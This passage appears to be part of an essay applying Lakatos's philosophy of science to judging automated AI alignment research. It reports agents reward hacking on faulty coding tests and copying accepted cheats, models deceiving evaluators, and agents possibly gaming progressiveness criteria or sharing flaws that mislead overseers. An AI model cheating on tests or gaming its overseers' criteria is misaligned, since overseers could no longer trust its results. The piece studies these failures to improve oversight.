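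A programme can therefore meet Lakatos's standard and still mislead its overseer. Suppose a team claims that a training method makes models honest, and correctly predicts that the method will work on five new audits and at three model sizes, but will fail if the training data lack a certain feature. The programme is progressive, but its results support only the claim that the method makes models honest in situations like the audits. The claim that a far more capable model will be honest when it could gain a lot by lying goes much further, and nobody has confirmed any of the additional content. Similarly, Newton's mechanics passed almost every test for two centuries, partly because nobody could test it at speeds close to that of light.

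The best reply is that researchers may never have to make such a large leap. If capabilities grow in small steps, each new model will be only slightly outside the range researchers have already tested. In *can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests training an AI system on problems of one difficulty and checking it on harder ones that people can still judge. Success on the harder problems is some evidence of how the system will do on problems too hard for people to judge. A reader of Griffin's note similarly argued that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as companies release them more often. An overseer could test this by asking the programme, before anyone trains the next model, to forecast how it will behave. A good forecasting record over several generations would be use-novel evidence that the programme's claims extend beyond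 the models it has studied.

However, a small increase in a model's ability can greatly expand its opportunities to do harm. At some point a model will for the first time be able to do serious harm without being caught, and its predecessors' good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do then. Griffin thinks the disagreement depends partly on how continuous progress will be, and partly on how much we can learn about superhuman systems from today's experiments.

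### When the correction comes too late

Lakatos could treat his verdicts as provisional because scientists had time to correct them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that correction usually works. Nineteenth-century physicists were wrong about the ether, but physics still progressed because people kept testing and revising their ideas. Correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. It can also be slow. Astronomers waited 56 years for an explanation of Mercury's motion, but their mistaken search for the planet Vulcan harmed nobody. A laboratory that wrongly trusts an alignment programme may deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

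Feyerabend's objection to time limits was about giving up on a programme too early. In alignment, relying on one too early may be the more expensive mistake, and a laboratory that follows the plan above has to avoid it at every generation. Suppose ten successive assessments each have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

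After the first error, a flawed model would help produce evidence about its successor, so later assessments would probably be less reliable than the first.

Recent experience gives some reason for optimism. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalls that several models worried Anthropic's researchers in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception. By the end of the year, automated audits rated the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as better aligned. Leike concludes that simple interventions are very effective. Here researchers found problems, fixed them and checked the results, as Lakatos would have expected of a healthy science.

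Leike also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what current models produce. Even so, some corrections were narrow. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots, for example, did not stop it from misbehaving in unfamiliar situations. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that this will remain true as models become more capable. Carlsmith is concerned about the stakes, because researchers can start again when an error ruins a capabilities experiment, but may not get a second attempt if there is an error in the argument that a dangerous model is safe.

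### Ten confirmations and one shared flaw

Bowkis and colleagues imagine agents writing ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is safe. All ten rely on the same theory of how language models behave, such as the idea that training selects one of many characters the model has learned to play. If that theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may fail, even though a reviewer couldn't find a mistake by reading any one paper on its own.

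A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an overseer gives a safety claim a prior probability of 0.2. If the claim is true, every experiment will support it. If it is false, each experiment still has a 0.5 chance of supporting it. When the experiments are independent, the probability that all ten support a false claim is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and Bayes' rule gives

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 0.996

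Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the experiments share a flaw that makes them support the claim whether or not it is true. The probability that all ten support a false claim becomes

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the posterior is only 0.71.

| Confirmations | Probability if independent | Probability with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
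| 10 | 0.996 | 0.71 |
| 100 | Above 0.9999 | 0.71 |

If the experiments might share a flaw, another 90 confirmations of the same kind would barely raise the probability, while one experiment that could not have the flaw would raise it from 0.71 to 0.83.

Too many successes can even count against a claim. Even a true claim should sometimes fail, so a long run of successes suggests that something is wrong with the tests. Suppose a true claim passes each test only 90% of the time, unless the flaw is present. The overseer's probability that the claim is true then rises to 0.56 after six confirmations in a row, but falls to 0.51 after ten.

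Agents can share a flaw because they have the same weights and training data, because the same reviewers approved their work, or because they use the same methods. Overseers can find some of these connections easily, for example when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Comparing papers in pairs will miss others, because evidence from many papers can be connected even when the evidence from any two is independent. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

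Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss the same problem for safety techniques. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together about once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they will all fail one time in ten, so using ten is no safer than using one. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong training were all vulnerable to the same five conditions, while debate between AI systems and a method of adjusting a model's internal representations shared only one weakness. The ratings are exploratory judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that an overseer could choose a second line of research by looking for one that would fail for different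 reasons from the first.

Human scientists share assumptions too, as the physicists who believed in the ether did, but different laboratories usually have different training, equipment and rivalries. An overseer who runs a thousand copies of one model has to create such differences on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues also mention diagrams that engineers use to map which pieces of evidence depend on which, but these help only with connections that somebody has noticed. Leike suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. That would remove lucky results, but every replication would share any flaw in the measure itself.

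### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up a flaw that most of them did not start with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions told the agent not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain why if it could not finish the task properly.

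In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly helped. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents where submissions had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

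In the first experiment, the agents that cheated after seeing an example wrote their own code instead of copying the example. An overseer comparing their programs would have found several different solutions that all passed the test, which looks like independent confirmation.

The cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, an earlier accepted cheat made little difference. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but their effect depended on timing. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one that the record had already accepted.

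Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. All the tasks were programming problems with a definite right answer. A flawed way of measuring honesty might spread faster among alignment agents because it would be harder to recognise, or more slowly because its benefits would be less obvious. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. An overseer who wants independent confirmations should also keep the agents from seeing each other's results until all have finished.

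### When the criteria become the target

Vaid found that describing how work would be judged led more agents to cheat, even when they had not seen a cheat. Of 68 agents working alone who were told that code would be "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents who started with an empty record and were not told this, four did.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. The same could happen if an overseer used Lakatos's criteria to reward agents for progressive research, because training would favour whatever the overseer judged progressive. An agent might run a small private trial and then register its result as a bold prediction. It might start with a needlessly weak version of a theory so that each repair could add content. Or it might write a research plan so broad that any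 later step seemed to follow from it. The agent need not intend to deceive, because training strengthens any habit that is rewarded.

Suppose that 20 of 100 research programmes are sound, and that the criteria at first label 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the others progressive. Then 24 programmes get the label, and 16 of them (two-thirds) are sound. Now suppose that, after AI systems are trained to earn the label, all the sound programmes and 60% of the others get it. Then 68 programmes get the label, and only 20 of them (29%) are sound. The overseer would see the number of programmes labelled progressive nearly triple, although the total number of sound programmes hadn't changed.

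Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to grow when agents start to design the measures of alignment as well as the methods. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that tried to improve scores on it. In Lakatos's terms, the agents would help decide what counts as confirmation.

Human scientists also work for rewards, and science has survived this partly because reviewers don't control how experiments turn out. A risky prediction that comes true is harder to fake than a persuasive paper, as long as someone else chooses and runs the test. An overseer can also keep the criteria out of training and use them only for occasional audits, like a held-out test. But this protects less if the overseer keeps funding the agents that do best in the audits. Lakatos wanted journals and research foundations to act on verdicts of degeneration, which would have given human scientists the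 same incentive to look progressive.

### Research that predicts nothing measurable

Carlsmith thinks people can judge much empirical alignment research like normal science, by asking, as Lakatos did, what new, testable predictions a hypothesis makes. He distinguishes this and "number-go-up" work from "conceptual research", which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include early proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge, attempts to define agency mathematically, and overall strategies for building AI safely. He thinks people are much worse at evaluating conceptual research, because they often disagree about it and rarely resolve their disagreements.

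Lakatos's criteria offer little help in judging conceptual alignment research. A precise definition of agency might be valuable even if it predicts nothing, but an overseer who applied the criteria strictly would have to call the work degenerating or leave it unclassified. Funding only research with confirmed predictions could leave conceptual work that later experiments depend on without support.

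Carlsmith's answer is partly that fewer ideas belong in this category than people suppose. Whether an idea belongs depends on how others can check it, not on how much abstract thought went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. He asks how much untestable conceptual research engineers needed before they could build rockets or nuclear reactors. Ideas can also change category. Researchers spent years discussing AI systems that pretend to be aligned before models were capable enough to experiment on.

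He also sees advantages in the empirical part of alignment. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, whereas alignment researchers can inspect a model's internals, change them and repeat experiments at computer speed. The experiments often need less computing power than capabilities research. These conditions suit Lakatos's criteria, because a team can make a prediction, test it and revise its explanation within days. Anthropic's work on ethical advice shows how much an assessor can see in such conditions.

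Carlsmith does not expect empirical research to be enough to align superintelligence. He aims first for AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and is cautiously optimistic that building them won't require a major untestable advance. But he admits that the argument for such a system's safety would still be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues add that even experiments that seem clear-cut involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. Lakatos's criteria can help an overseer assess the programmes that supply the evidence, but they give no rule for deciding from that evidence whether to deploy a system.

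### Can anyone make the judging easier?

Leike thinks automated research can go a long way before it needs such judgements. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example by using the performance gap recovered for weak-to-strong training and automated audits for finished models. Alignment researchers will also be able to follow what an AI researcher of human ability is doing, since it works in their own field. This is a good reply for the near future, but it relies on the measures. In Anthropic's April study, a method that scored well on such a measure brought no clear gain in production. Leike also reports that much of Anthropic's 2025 research on supervising capable models went into hard fuzzy tasks, with little progress.

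Researchers could also train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to harder ones. For instance, learning to predict the results of existing honesty tests might make an agent better at designing a test that reveals a dishonest model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the agent would learn only how models behave in those tests. Better predictions will not help if the tests measure honesty poorly. Confirming that the skill has carried over also requires judging the harder task, which was the original difficulty. A detailed theory of how training generalises might solve this, but researchers do not have one.

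Alternatively, people could break a hard judgement into parts that are easier to check. In a debate, for example, two AI systems dispute a claim until their disagreement comes down to one step, and a person judges only that step. An overseer could divide the question of whether a programme is progressive in a similar way:

- Did the agent register the prediction before the test?
- Did the prediction come true?
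- How likely was the result if the theory was false?
- Did the last repair follow from the programme's central idea?

Records can settle the first two, and independent forecasters can help with the third. The last still requires judgement, but it is narrower than the original question. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing a question this way helps whenever each part is easier to judge than the whole. Their main objection concerns combining the answers. Debate suits a chain of logical steps, where one bad step defeats the argument, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. The example of the ten confirmations shows how far wrong the overall estimate can be when someone misses a connection between them.

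One suggested way to reduce the number of connections is to have an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. Its success would measure how much the new studies preserved. People could then check the few studies closely. However, if all the original research shared a flaw, a faithful summary would probably contain it too.

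Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to improve these methods, because researchers can test many of them on questions with known answers. They could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for alignment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses its own agents to look for them.

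The two sides therefore recommend some of the same experiments but disagree about how much success would prove. Finding planted errors shows that a method can catch the kinds of errors people know how to plant, but Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about errors nobody has thought of.
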